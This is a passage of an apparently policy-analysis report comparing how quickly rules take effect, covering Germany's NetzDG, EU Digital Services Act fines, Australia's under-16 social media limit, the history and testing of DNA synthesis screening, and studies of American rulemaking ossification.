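Andres and Slivko compared followers of Germany's far-right party, the AfD, with followers of its Austrian counterpart. Both groups tweeted in German, but the law applied only in Germany. They analyzed more than 160,000 tweets about migration and religion, from 18 months before the law's duties began to 18 months after. A program scored each tweet for hatefulness. Relative to the Austrians, the intensity of hate in the Germans' tweets fell by 6% to 11%, and the number of hateful tweets fell by 11%, or about one per user every three months. Their tweets on other subjects did not change.

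Jiménez Durán and colleagues compared users within Germany, using tweets that contained the German word for refugee. After the law, toxicity fell by 19% among the users who had been most toxic beforehand, relative to other users, and by about 5% among AfD followers. The second figure is more reliable, because people chosen for being unusually hateful in one period are likely to be somewhat less hateful in the next, regardless of the law.

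They also estimated that, after the law, offline anti-refugee crimes fell by 1% more in municipalities with one standard deviation more AfD Facebook followers per head. The reduction was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one person, which suggests that the law made it harder to organise attacks online. They then compared Germany with an artificial "Germany" without the law, built from data on 21 other countries, which implied about 250 fewer hate crimes a year. Attitudes to refugees did not improve. The crime estimates are plausible but fragile, because the refugee crisis was subsiding at the same time and countries count hate crimes differently.

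An audit of Twitter's removals gives a much bleaker picture. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, sampled from all 375 million public tweets posted in one 24-hour period in September 2022. Native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets, and the researchers found that about 80% of the hateful ones were still online five months later. Violent hate speech was no more likely to disappear than the rest, and Twitter removed scams and pornography far more reliably. Germany's NetzDG had been in force for almost five years, but hateful tweets in German were no more likely to disappear than those in languages whose speakers had no such law.

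These findings are consistent if the law changed what people wrote more than what Twitter deleted. Andres and Slivko attribute the decline in their data to users toning down their own posts. The two studies could count only tweets still online when the researchers collected them, so they cannot fully separate caution from deletion. The audit also used a different measure, Twitter's own definition of hateful conduct, and some tweets that broke Twitter's rules may have been legal in Germany. The law also did not require Twitter to act until it received a complaint.

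Fines gave platforms little reason to delete more. By September 2021 only one fine under NetzDG had taken legal effect, €5 million against Facebook for a faulty compliance report. In 2022 the authorities fined Telegram €5.125 million for having no reporting channel and no legal representative in Germany. Tonneau and colleagues note that both fines were for procedural failures, not for failing to remove hate speech. They calculate that enough human reviewers, guided by software that ranks suspicious posts, could have prevented 80% of engagement with German hate speech for about $21 million a year. That is less than half the maximum fine, so in theory the threat of a fine was large enough to justify the spending.

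In interviews for *New school speech regulation as a regulatory strategy against hate speech*, civil society groups that work with the targets of online hate said NetzDG had made little difference to how much hate speech people saw. The paper argues that faster deletion does not change the recommendation systems that spread hateful posts.

### The free-speech objection

Three days before the Bundestag voted, the Allianz für Meinungsfreiheit (2017), a coalition of civil society groups, trade associations and legal experts, published an appeal titled *Schnelligkeit zu Lasten der Gründlichkeit* ("Speed at the expense of thoroughness"). Its members feared the bill would restrict free expression, because a platform could be fined for leaving an illegal post online but risked only annoying a user if it deleted a legal one. With 24 hours to decide, a cautious company would delete. ARTICLE 19 (2017),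 a free-expression organisation, added that the law was setting a dangerous example for governments that already used criminal law against their critics.

*Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online* (2024), a report by the think tank The Future of Free Speech, provides the most striking evidence of over-removal. The think tank tracked nearly 1.3 million comments on 60 large Facebook pages and YouTube channels in France, Germany and Sweden over two weeks in summer 2023, and had lawyers assess the deleted ones. In Germany, 99.7% of the deleted Facebook comments and 98.9% of the deleted YouTube comments were legal. The figure was 94.6% on both platforms in Sweden, and lower still in France.

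These numbers do not establish that NetzDG caused platforms to delete legal comments. Researchers could not tell whether the platform, the page's owner or the commenter had deleted a comment, and only the platform faced penalties under NetzDG. Platforms also ban many kinds of legal material, such as spam, under their own rules. If the law had made Facebook delete too readily, the deletion rate should have been higher in Germany than elsewhere, but German Facebook pages lost 0.58% of comments, compared with 1.19% in France and 0.46% in Sweden. On YouTube, though, Germany had the highest rate of the three, at over 11%. Germans who knew the law may also have posted fewer illegal comments, which would raise the legal share of deleted comments.

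Supporters of the law can point out that platforms rejected most complaints. The Counter Extremism Project (2019) found that Facebook removed 21.2% of the content reported to it under NetzDG and Twitter removed 10.8%, which does not suggest that they deleted posts indiscriminately. But these rates miss some removals, because Facebook and other platforms also deleted posts under their own rules before the legal procedure applied. Jiménez Durán and colleagues found no sign that users talked more about censorship or avoided controversial subjects, and estimated that the law increased the number of people using the affected platforms by about 8%.

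The German government published its promised three-year evaluation of the law in September 2020, but the government also lacked the data to judge whether platforms were deleting the right posts, according to the University of Mannheim's *Data-driven Analysis of Hate Speech on German Twitter*. In 2021 parliament amended the law and, among other changes, gave users a way to contest removals, which addressed a weakness that critics had identified before the law passed. The revision time was about three and a half years.

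If people toned down their own posts, the free-speech argument is harder to resolve. The law's supporters would count it as a success if someone stopped calling refugees vermin for fear of a complaint, but critics would ask whether the law had silenced other people too. The comparison with Austria is somewhat reassuring because German users' tweets on other subjects stayed the same, but it covers only far-right sympathisers on one platform.

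ARTICLE 19's warning that other countries would copy Germany's law is harder to dismiss. By 2020 at least 25 countries had passed laws requiring platforms to remove toxic content, according to a count cited in *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024), though some would no doubt have done so without Germany's example. France's parliament passed the Avia law, with a 24-hour removal deadline, in May 2020, but the Constitutional Council struck down its main provisions five weeks later. *The NetzDG and the Avia Law* (Lewis, 2023) attributes the contrast with Germany to different constitutional theories and social conditions. Germany had also legislated quickly, and its law lasted until the EU replaced it, so speed alone does not explain the French outcome.

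Despite the longer European process, Alkiviadou (2025), in *Moderating Hate or Moderating Rights*, objects to the DSA as well as NetzDG because both hand decisions about speech to profit-driven companies that rely heavily on automated tools. She works for the think tank that ran the comment study. But the DSA contains safeguards that the original German law lacked, including a right to challenge removals, and a regulator can ban a platform only if the case meets a very high legal threshold and a court is involved.

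### The first Digital Services Act fines

The Commission could use its powers over the largest platforms from August 2023. It opened a case against X that December and fined the company €120 million on December 5, 2025, almost two years later and almost five years after proposing the law. *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (Bellissens, 2026) reports that the Commission fined X for giving its blue "verified" badge to anyone who paid, keeping an inaccurate public record of its advertisements and obstructing researchers who wanted its data. A separate investigation into X's handling of illegal content was still open.

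The digital rights network EDRi welcomed the fine as proof that the law "can bite" in *EU stands up to Big Tech with €120 million fine to X* (2025). In response to the fine, X proposed fixes, which the Commission accepted in July 2026, according to Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026). Elon Musk is still trying to have the fine overturned, and the American government has joined the case on his side, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

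Shopping sites have received larger fines. The Commission fined Temu €200 million and in October 2026 approved its compliance plan (Euronews, *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan*, 2026). That July, it fined AliExpress €550 million, then a record, for failing to stop sales of counterfeit and unsafe goods (Stan, *AliExpress fine*, 2026). None of these three fines was for hate speech, foreign interference or harm to children, the dangers that had made social media regulation urgent.

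Cases on those dangers are moving slowly. In July 2026 the Commission accused Meta of building addictive features such as infinite scrolling into Facebook and Instagram (MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026)), and two weeks later it accused TikTok of failing to protect minors. On December 3, in proceedings opened in April 2024, it preliminarily found that Meta had not protected users from scam advertisements. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes a risk that stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual risk assessments, so the duty to assess risks apparently did little to reduce it.

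The DSA has adapted well in one respect. Its strictest duties depend on the size of a service's audience, so the Commission can extend them to new products without new legislation. In August 2026 it extended them to Reddit, the gaming platform Roblox and ChatGPT, which launched after the EU adopted the law and which the Commission classed as a search engine.

Britain began enforcing its rules more recently. Ofcom can fine companies up to 10% of their global turnover, but its first fine under the Online Safety Act, in October 2025, was £20,000 against the message board 4chan for ignoring its requests for information. By May 2026, Meta had gone to the High Court to challenge how Ofcom calculates penalties.

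### Australia's age limit in its first year

Australian children's social media habits changed little at first after the country introduced its limit for under-16s. Researchers at the University of Newcastle, in New South Wales, surveyed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 before the limit took effect and again three months afterwards. Their results appeared in the *British Medical Journal* and are summarised in Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). More than 85% of those under 16 still used restricted platforms. About two-thirds had encountered an age check, usually a request to state their age or submit a photo. Between 15% and 19% said they had used a fake account, and up to 29% had used somebody else's. Daily use held steady among 12- and 13-year-olds and fell slightly among those aged 14 and 15. It rose among those over 16, whom the law does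 not cover, so the limit may have contributed to the small fall among 14- and 15-year-olds.

The regulator's own survey shows a clearer effect on accounts. The share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% just before and around the start of the limit to 42.1% in March and April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026). But 81.5% had still used one of the platforms in the previous four weeks. The Act restricts accounts, and children can often watch videos without one, so platforms could comply fully while children kept using them.

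Some critics had expected children to move to less supervised services. *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports survey results that show no statistically significant change in the use of AI chatbots, one possible substitute.

The Australian government compares its social media age limit to the minimum drinking age, which many teenagers also break (iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026)). The comparison is partly fair, because a widely broken age limit can still change what parents allow. The Newcastle researchers also say the full effect may take years to appear. But shops have to refuse to sell alcohol to a 14-year-old, whereas many platforms asked children their age and accepted the answer. Because most children stayed on social media, the results so far are better evidence of how well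 those checks work than of whether keeping children off would improve their health. The High Court was due to hear challenges to the law in November 2026.

Other governments acted before the Newcastle team announced its findings in late June. In March 2026, Indonesia began enforcing a minimum age of 16 on platforms it considers high-risk. Xinhua reported on the day of the announcement that Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye had all moved to advance similar legislation. Britain did so less than a year after its child-safety duties, which had taken nearly eight years to prepare, came into force.

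## Tests of safeguards: synthetic biology

Researchers learned how weak Australia's age checks were by surveying teenagers after the law took effect. Researchers can test the main safeguard on synthetic DNA more directly. They can send companies disguised orders for something dangerous, or run disguised sequences through the companies' software, count how many get through, and repeat the test when the technology improves.

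DNA synthesis companies chemically build DNA from sequences that customers supply. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes a scientist in Boston or Bangalore who sends off a sequence and receives a vial of genetic material within days. Biologists use this service to develop vaccines and medicines, but it could also supply part of a dangerous virus. The companies are a convenient checkpoint because a sequence on a computer can't infect anybody until someone makes the DNA.

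Companies that screen their orders check the customer's identity and use software to compare the ordered sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a close match, an expert decides whether to fill the order, ask for more information or refuse.

The danger became public in July 2002, when Eckard Wimmer and colleagues at the State University of New York at Stony Brook announced that they had made infectious poliovirus from its published sequence and commercially available DNA. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) write in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, a RAND history, that virologists were not surprised. Scientists had produced polio from cloned DNA in the early 1980s, but they had needed the real virus to start. Wimmer told *The New York Times* that the experiment was meant to warn that terrorists could make biological weapons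 "without needing the real thing".

### Controlling the experiments

Governments could intervene in the research or in the sale of DNA, and the American government began with the research. In 2004 the National Academies published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, written by a committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink. The report listed seven kinds of experiment that should be reviewed for possible misuse, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or a vaccine stop working, and proposed a national advisory board. The government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity that year. The response took about two years, though the board could only advise.

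In late 2011 the board had to judge experiments that fitted Fink's list exactly. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. The US government had funded both teams, and both had written up their results before the board saw the work. In December the board advised *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in such work, and the pause lasted a year.

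The board changed its mind in March after reading revised versions of the papers, though it split 12 to 6 over Fouchier's. The journals had published both by the end of June. The Dutch government also made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he could send his paper to *Science*. American cryptographers had faced similar pressure over export controls in the 1970s.

American officials reacted quickly to the dispute. On March 29, 2012, about six months after Fouchier first described his results at a conference, they told agencies to review the research they funded on 15 pathogens and toxins. In October 2014, after a summer of safety failures in federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza or two dangerous coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, deadlier or more contagious. The pause lasted until December 2017, when officials introduced a procedure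 for reviewing such proposals before funding them. Replacing the pause took the government more than three years, compared with the seven months biologists had taken to replace their 1974 moratorium with safety rules.

A broader policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed an executive order that told officials to rewrite it. In July 2026 the White House issued a new policy on high-risk research. Its first principle, according to the NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, is that some research is "too risky to pursue" (Nextgov, *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026). His examples include dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities.

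### Controlling the orders

Companies began screening DNA orders before any government asked them to. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the American firm Blue Heron tested software that checked its orders against the pathogens and toxins the government already regulated.

Congress's first law on the subject, in December 2004, made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without permission, punishable by 25 years to life in prison. The law covered any virus containing at least 85% of smallpox's gene sequence, which arguably included the virus used in the smallpox vaccine. DNA companies worried that an innocent order could make them accomplices to a serious crime. Two years later, the advisory board recommended repealing the law.

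In June 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name to have a short fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London. That December the advisory board recommended compulsory common standards for screening, and that federally funded scientists buy only from companies that complied. Officials from several agencies, who began meeting in June 2007, preferred voluntary guidelines because these would be easier to update and would not need a new regulator. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued its guidelines in October 2010. According to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, no other national government had published any.

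The guidelines were hard to update. HHS had promised regular reviews but made no concerted effort until 2018, when Canadian scientists published their assembly of horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. Scientists had thought this infeasible because the virus is so large. HHS held several meetings that year, let the review lapse and restarted it in August 2020. Its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023) appeared in October 2023, thirteen years after the original.

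The volume of public comment can't explain the delay. *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security* reports 15 unique comments in 2020 and 26 in 2022. The FAA received nearly 3,100 on drone flights beyond the operator's sight. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, revised its own screening protocol in 2017, 2020 and 2024. Marchant's argument that soft law is quick to revise holds for the consortium but not for HHS.

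An executive order on AI nearly made screening compulsory for federally funded researchers. In October 2023 President Biden told the White House science office to write a screening framework, partly because officials feared that AI would help people misuse biology. The office published its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) six months later. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, the first stage was due to apply from April 26, 2025, and a stricter second stage from October 2026.

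President Trump withdrew Biden's AI order in January 2025. On May 5, nine days after the first stage of the DNA screening framework was due to begin, he gave officials 90 days to revise or replace it. The replacement came on November 5, 2026, 15 months after the deadline, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two staff members of the nonproliferation group NTI. The new policy will apply in full from October 2027.

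In the meantime, researchers did not know which rules to follow. Epstein and colleagues describe the 2024 framework as rescinded, but the official notice, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, said that agencies would revise or replace it. Some researchers believed the framework had cancelled the 2023 guidance, which would have left them with no guidance.

| US government action | Date | Time since synthetic poliovirus (July 2002) |
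|---|---|---|
| Crime of synthesising smallpox virus | December 2004 | 2 years 5 months |
| Voluntary screening guidelines | October 2010 | 8 years 3 months |
| Revised guidelines | October 2023 | 21 years 3 months |
| First funding condition due to apply | April 2025 | 22 years 9 months |
| Replacement policy issued | November 2026 | 24 years 4 months |
| Replacement policy due to apply in full | October 2027 | 25 years 3 months |

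The time it took to make a rule depends on what counts as the rule. A rule covering only smallpox took under two and a half years, but a general duty to buy from companies that screen took more than 24. Counting the 2024 framework might shorten the second figure, but that framework applied for nine days at most. The advisory board had recommended the November 2026 policy's funding condition almost twenty years earlier.

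### What the tests found

In 2024 Edison, Toner and Esvelt placed disguised orders with 38 companies for pieces of DNA from the 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people. Of these companies, 36 were willing to supply them. Twelve of the companies belonged to the industry consortium.

The consortium called the study misleading because the companies knew that the orders came from prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It said its members had screened both the customer and the sequence correctly. The objection has some merit, since the customer check exists to let legitimate scientists buy sensitive material. But because the companies knew who was ordering, the study does not show how many of the 36 would have sold the same DNA to a stranger.

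The next test looked at the screening software. AI tools can now redesign a protein so that its sequence changes while its shape, and perhaps its function, stays the same. Software that looks for similarities to known sequences may not recognise the result. In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft produced thousands of redesigned versions of the toxin ricin on a computer and asked two large DNA companies to check them. Wittmann recalled that the redesigned version "sailed right through" the screening.

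They then brought in more DNA companies and makers of screening software for a larger study, which Wittmann, Alexanian, Bartling and colleagues (2025) published in *Science* as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports that the team generated about 76,000 versions of 72 harmful proteins. The software flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the redesigned ones. The team then wrote a fix and sent it to DNA companies around the world. The updated software missed about 3% of the redesigned proteins. Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* says the work took ten months.

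Nobody made any of these proteins, so the study can't show how many would have worked. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* (2025), Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues examined that question with harmless stand-in proteins. They concluded that the design tools of the time could not reliably rewrite a protein so that it both kept working and escaped detection. Many of the missed 3% would therefore probably not have worked. But an attacker would need only one that did, and the finding applies only to the tools of 2025.

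*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) retested four recently updated programs on redesigned proteins split into fragments. Two of the programs reliably caught fragments as short as 50 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, without further changes, and the other two improved after an upgrade. These results exceeded the standard in the 2024 framework. Horvitz still called for new screening methods because design tools keep improving.

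All of these programs need something known to compare an order with. A scientist commenting on the 2025 study for the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, thought that predicting harmful proteins nobody has made yet would be a significant challenge.

Horvitz helped run the original test, write the fix and check it again, so the evidence that the fix works comes largely from its makers. Real attacks provide almost no evidence about whether screening works. James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at the DNA company Twist Bioscience, told reporters that "close to zero" people have tried to order harmful proteins. If a company has never stopped an attack, that could mean its screening deters people, or that nobody would have tried anyway.

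### Ten months for a fix, decades for a rule

The software fix took ten months, while HHS took thirteen years to revise its guidelines. The fix was faster partly because it needed few people's consent. According to Microsoft, a small group worked in confidence and followed a practice from computer security, repairing the flaw before announcing it. The group shared details with people who could have repeated the experiment within hours anyway. A government that worked this secretly would be hard to hold to account. Horvitz hopes that companies will eventually update screening software as routinely as Windows.

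The comparison is also a little unfair, because a fix improves the software but can't make a company install it, or screen at all, as a rule can. When Kane and Parker interviewed 18 companies involved in screening for a study published in 2024, they found that methods varied, and blamed the lack of standard oversight. Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set targets for 2030 that depend on both better software and wider screening: more than 80% of companies should screen orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

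The way officials write a rule affects how often they have to rewrite it. The 2010 guidelines prescribed the method of matching each stretch of 200 nucleotides to the most similar known sequence, and they became outdated as better methods appeared. The November 2026 policy instead requires companies to use software that NIST, the federal standards agency, has verified. NIST will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and run its own tests with disguised orders. A better detection method should not require a new policy.

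This relies heavily on one agency, NIST. Biden's order had already told NIST to produce specifications for screening and the Department of Homeland Security to develop tests, but neither had finished when Trump withdrew the order 15 months later. NIST's new duties are "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, says that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money. The Chinese science reporter 王 (2026) relays his comments from *Science* in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("The US introduces new rules on synthetic DNA").

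### Voluntary or compulsory screening

In 2010 Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, defended the voluntary guidelines as cheap, adaptable and easy for other countries to copy. The main evidence for this view is a 2015 report by the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research centre, which found that companies widely followed the guidelines. Some scientists think screening is largely symbolic, because building a virus from its sequence takes practical skill and there are other ways to obtain a pathogen.

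The 2015 finding may be consistent with the 2024 test. Following the guidelines meant looking for close matches to regulated pathogens, so a company could have done so and still missed a disguised order.

The case for compulsory screening is partly economic. DNA has become much cheaper to make, but employing experts to examine suspicious orders has not become cheaper, so screening takes up a growing share of the cost. Companies that skip it can undercut those that screen. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argues that a universal rule would protect responsible companies from being undercut in this way.

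Many of the companies support a law. In June 2026 leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter calling for one, alongside the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by FAI, a think tank that helped to organise the letter. Encryption companies, by contrast, fought the government's controls for most of the 1990s. Industry support should make a law easier to pass, but Mehta and Hopkins warn in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026) that large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones and may gain from rules that keep rivals out.

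The November 2026 policy is a compromise between the two approaches. Scientists with federal life sciences grants must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more, verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. Scientists who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years. One scientist's violation can also count against a whole university.

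Like the NIH Guidelines of 1976, the policy applies only to people who take federal money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, one of the researchers behind the 2024 test, hopes that suppliers will screen every customer once they have to screen some, but the policy doesn't require it. Gronvall, who welcomes screening as one measure among many, points out that the policy covers new benchtop machines but not those already in laboratories. Manufacturers may offer to replace or buy back the old ones, but they don't have to.

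Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to every supplier. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced one of them in January 2026. Under their bill, the Commerce Department would have to list dangerous sequences, and companies would have to screen every buyer's orders for them. NTI wants Congress to merge the bills and pass the result early in the session that begins in January 2027.

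The European Union may be the first to make screening mandatory. The Biotech Act, which the Commission proposed on December 16, 2025, would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the Union to screen orders. National authorities would audit the companies and could fine them up to 5% of their worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the Union to adopt the act in 2027. Britain issued guidance in October 2024 that resembles the 2023 American guidance, and companies face no penalty for ignoring it.

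China has no national guidance on screening, though some of its largest suppliers, including BGI, belong to the industry consortium and say they follow its protocol. American buyers account for roughly 30% to 40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, so foreign suppliers have a commercial reason to meet American standards. Suppliers with no American customers lack that incentive, and *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* notes that there is no binding global standard.

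## Statistics on how long rules and laws take

The FAA took 58 days to require drone owners to register, but it has spent nearly 16 months on its proposal for drone flights beyond the operator's sight. HHS took thirteen years to update a set of guidelines. Five case histories are too few to tell which of these times is typical. Larger samples exist, mostly for American federal agencies, and researchers have argued about them for decades.

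### The ossification claim

Many American legal scholars believe that rulemaking has become slow and rare because Congress, the White House and the courts kept adding steps to it. They call this *ossification*. Donald Elliott introduced the term at a Duke Law School conference in 1990, and Thomas McGarity spread it through a 1992 article.

Under notice-and-comment rulemaking, which the FAA skipped for drone registration, the Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to give only a "concise general" statement of its reasons for a final rule. In the late 1960s, courts began to demand much more. An agency could lose a lawsuit because its draft had not foreshadowed the final rule, or had left out a study the agency later relied on. Presidents added a White House review of costs and benefits, and Congress required further analyses, such as the effect on small businesses. According to the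 ossification claim, agencies respond by trying to finish most of the work before they publish a draft. If they still expect to lose in court, they may drop the rule or issue informal guidance, on which the public has no right to comment.

Jason Yackee and Susan Yackee, of the University of Wisconsin, noticed that most of the evidence for this claim came from case studies. If the claim was right, agencies after about 1975 should have issued fewer rules, abandoned more drafts, taken longer over each rule and relied more on informal substitutes. Their 2012 paper, *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, checked these predictions against the notice-and-comment rules that the Department of the Interior proposed from 1950 to 1990. They chose Interior because its main agencies existed throughout the period, whereas the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) dates only from 1970, and because its work is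 varied, from mining and grazing to endangered species and national parks. Matching 2,718 final rules to their drafts took more than a year.

Most of the predictions were wrong, though rules did take longer. The department issued over 50% more rules a year after 1975 than before. It finished 88% of its drafts, compared with 89% earlier, and the Yackees found no obvious shift to press releases, orders or other substitutes.

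| Share of Interior's final rules issued | Drafts published 1950–75 | Drafts published 1976–90 |
|---|---|---|
| Within 200 days of the draft | about 80% | about 40% |
| Within one year | about 90% | about 65% |
| Within two years | over 90% | about 90% |

Only 17 rules took five years or more. The Yackees considered the evidence for ossification weak because McGarity had described one to two years as usual for one agency in the 1960s, and most of Interior's later rules were finished within that time. But the same data can also be read as evidence for ossification, since the share of rules finished within 200 days halved, which is a large change even if the later pace was tolerable.

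Some of the extra time went into explaining the rules. In 1959 the National Park Service addressed public comments on one rule by stating only that it had considered "all relevant matters presented". It didn't describe the comments or say whether it had received any. For a 1986 rule on signs and structures in Lafayette Park, across from the White House, it wrote nearly 6,000 words summarizing and answering comments. The average length of its final rules grew from 849 words to 4,014.

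An earlier study by the Yackees, published in 2010, covered the whole federal government, using records from 1983 to 2006. Cary Coglianese, writing in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, describes its sample as 14,495 rules begun from 1988 onwards. Most took well under two years. After allowing for budgets and deadlines, the Yackees found that rules subject to White House review tended to finish sooner than others. Review was associated with extra delay only among the few rules that were already taking unusually long. The Yackees suspect that reviewed rules tend to finish sooner because agencies give more attention to rules that the White House will read.

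### The rules that matter most

Richard Pierce, a law professor at George Washington University, admired the Interior study but rejected its conclusion. In *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2012), he argues that the ossification claim was only ever about high-stakes, controversial rules, though he admits that its supporters, himself included, often stated it too broadly. Agencies issue thousands of rules a year, and few people object to most of them. Only about a hundred are "economically significant", the White House's category for rules with large economic effects, so an average across all rules mostly reflects the easy ones.

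Interior's record partly supports him. From 1974 to 1990, its Fish and Wildlife Service finished slightly less than 60% of its endangered species rules within a year of the draft, compared with virtually all of its other rules. The endangered species rules often involved difficult science or angry landowners.

Pierce also objects to starting the clock at the draft. He cites Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters, who studied 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution and found that the agency spent an average of four years on a rule before publishing the draft and a year and a half afterwards. At that ratio, a rule that took two years after its draft would have taken more than seven in all. Applying a ratio from toxic air pollution to hunting seasons in wildlife refuges is a stretch, but the FAA's drone rules followed a similar pattern, with more than two-thirds of the time passing before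 the public saw a draft. The Yackees acknowledged this gap, and the results of their 2010 study held up when they also tried starting the clock at the advance notices that agencies sometimes publish before a draft.

Pierce also rejects comparing the years before and after 1975, because courts were already making rulemaking harder in the 1960s and Supreme Court decisions in 1973 and 1978 removed some of the burden. He prefers to compare modern agencies with those of the nineteenth century. After Congress created a board of steamboat inspectors in 1852, with few required procedures and no review by the courts, the board cut boiler explosions by 80% within five years. The modern car safety agency needed almost twenty years to issue a rule on one well-known hazard. These cases are striking, but Pierce chose them knowing how they had turned out, a problem the Yackees were trying to avoid.

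His evidence on deadlines is stronger. Congress often sets deadlines for an agency's rules, and a 1985 study found that the EPA had met only 17% of 328 such deadlines in the Clean Air Act. Legislators lose nothing by setting a deadline, so some of these may have been unrealistic. Still, missing so many suggests that the agency was working far more slowly than Congress wanted.

Pierce conceded that nobody had systematically studied economically significant rules, and asked the Yackees to do it. Four years later the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen published *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* (2016), which used more than 20 years of federal records and found that these rules took 2.4 years on average. The average was 3.4 years for rules finished in 2015 and 3.8 for those finished in the first half of 2016. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration averaged 12.5 years. Its rule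 on silica dust took more than 19, although the agency expected it to save over 500 lives a year.

The group wants more regulation and fewer procedural steps, and its figures on duration are more convincing than its explanation for them. For example, economically significant rules with an advance notice took 4.4 years, twice as long as those without one. But Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) points out that agencies may publish these notices because a rule is complicated or contentious, in which case those difficulties, rather than the notice, would explain the delay.

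Legal Planet also compared the group's data with records of White House review. For economically significant rules, formal review took an average of 5.8% of the total time, or less than two months for a rule that takes two and a half years. Some rules wait much longer, as the drone rule is doing now. The average also excludes any time an agency spends preparing for the review.

The jump to 3.8 years may partly reflect a rush to finish rules before a presidency ends. According to GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2018), the Clinton, Bush and Obama administrations published about 2.5 times as many economically significant rules during the transition at the end of a presidency as at other times. When officials clear a backlog, they finish old rules, which raises the average age of completed rules even if no rule is moving more slowly. Public Citizen published its figures in June 2016, before Obama's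 transition period began, so a last-minute rush can't explain all of the increase.

The newest evidence comes from American states, which impose many of the same procedures. Yackee and Yackee (2025), in *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states*, surveyed 1,460 agency leaders across all 50 states. The responses suggested that state agencies write many rules and write them quickly, and they concluded that fears about procedural oversight may be exaggerated. Agency leaders are well placed to know how their agencies work, but they were reporting on their own performance.

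The two sides disagree less than their articles' titles suggest. A typical American rule takes a year or two to go from draft to final rule, and a major one takes two to four years after it first appears on an agency's agenda. Procedures have probably contributed to the delays, but nobody has separated their effect from the effects of difficult subjects and political opposition.

### What goes with speed

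Agencies also choose when to issue rules. In a 2017 paper, political scientist Rachel Potter analysed more than 11,000 rules from 150 federal bureaus. Rules slowed significantly when the president, Congress or the courts were likely to disagree with the agency. An agency can wait for the political climate to improve, or rush to finish a rule while its allies are in power. Potter found that the complexity of the rules did not explain the pattern, so agencies were not simply taking more care over rules that opponents would examine closely. But hostile politicians may have caused some of the delay themselves, for instance by asking for more information.

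If Potter is right, cutting procedural steps would speed up only some rules, because an agency waiting for an election would still wait.

The Interior Department drafted rules sooner when Congress ordered it to. Between 1950 and 1987, Congress passed 348 laws that gave the department new power to make rules. Of these, 69 said the department "shall" or "must" issue a rule, and the other 279 used looser language, often "may". About half of the laws with orders led to a draft rule within a year, compared with fewer than 20% of the others. After four years the figures were about 60% and 25%. The difference remained after controlling for the number of hearings, the length of the law, the department's workload and other factors. Some of it may still exist because Congress mainly gave orders when it already knew what rule it wanted.

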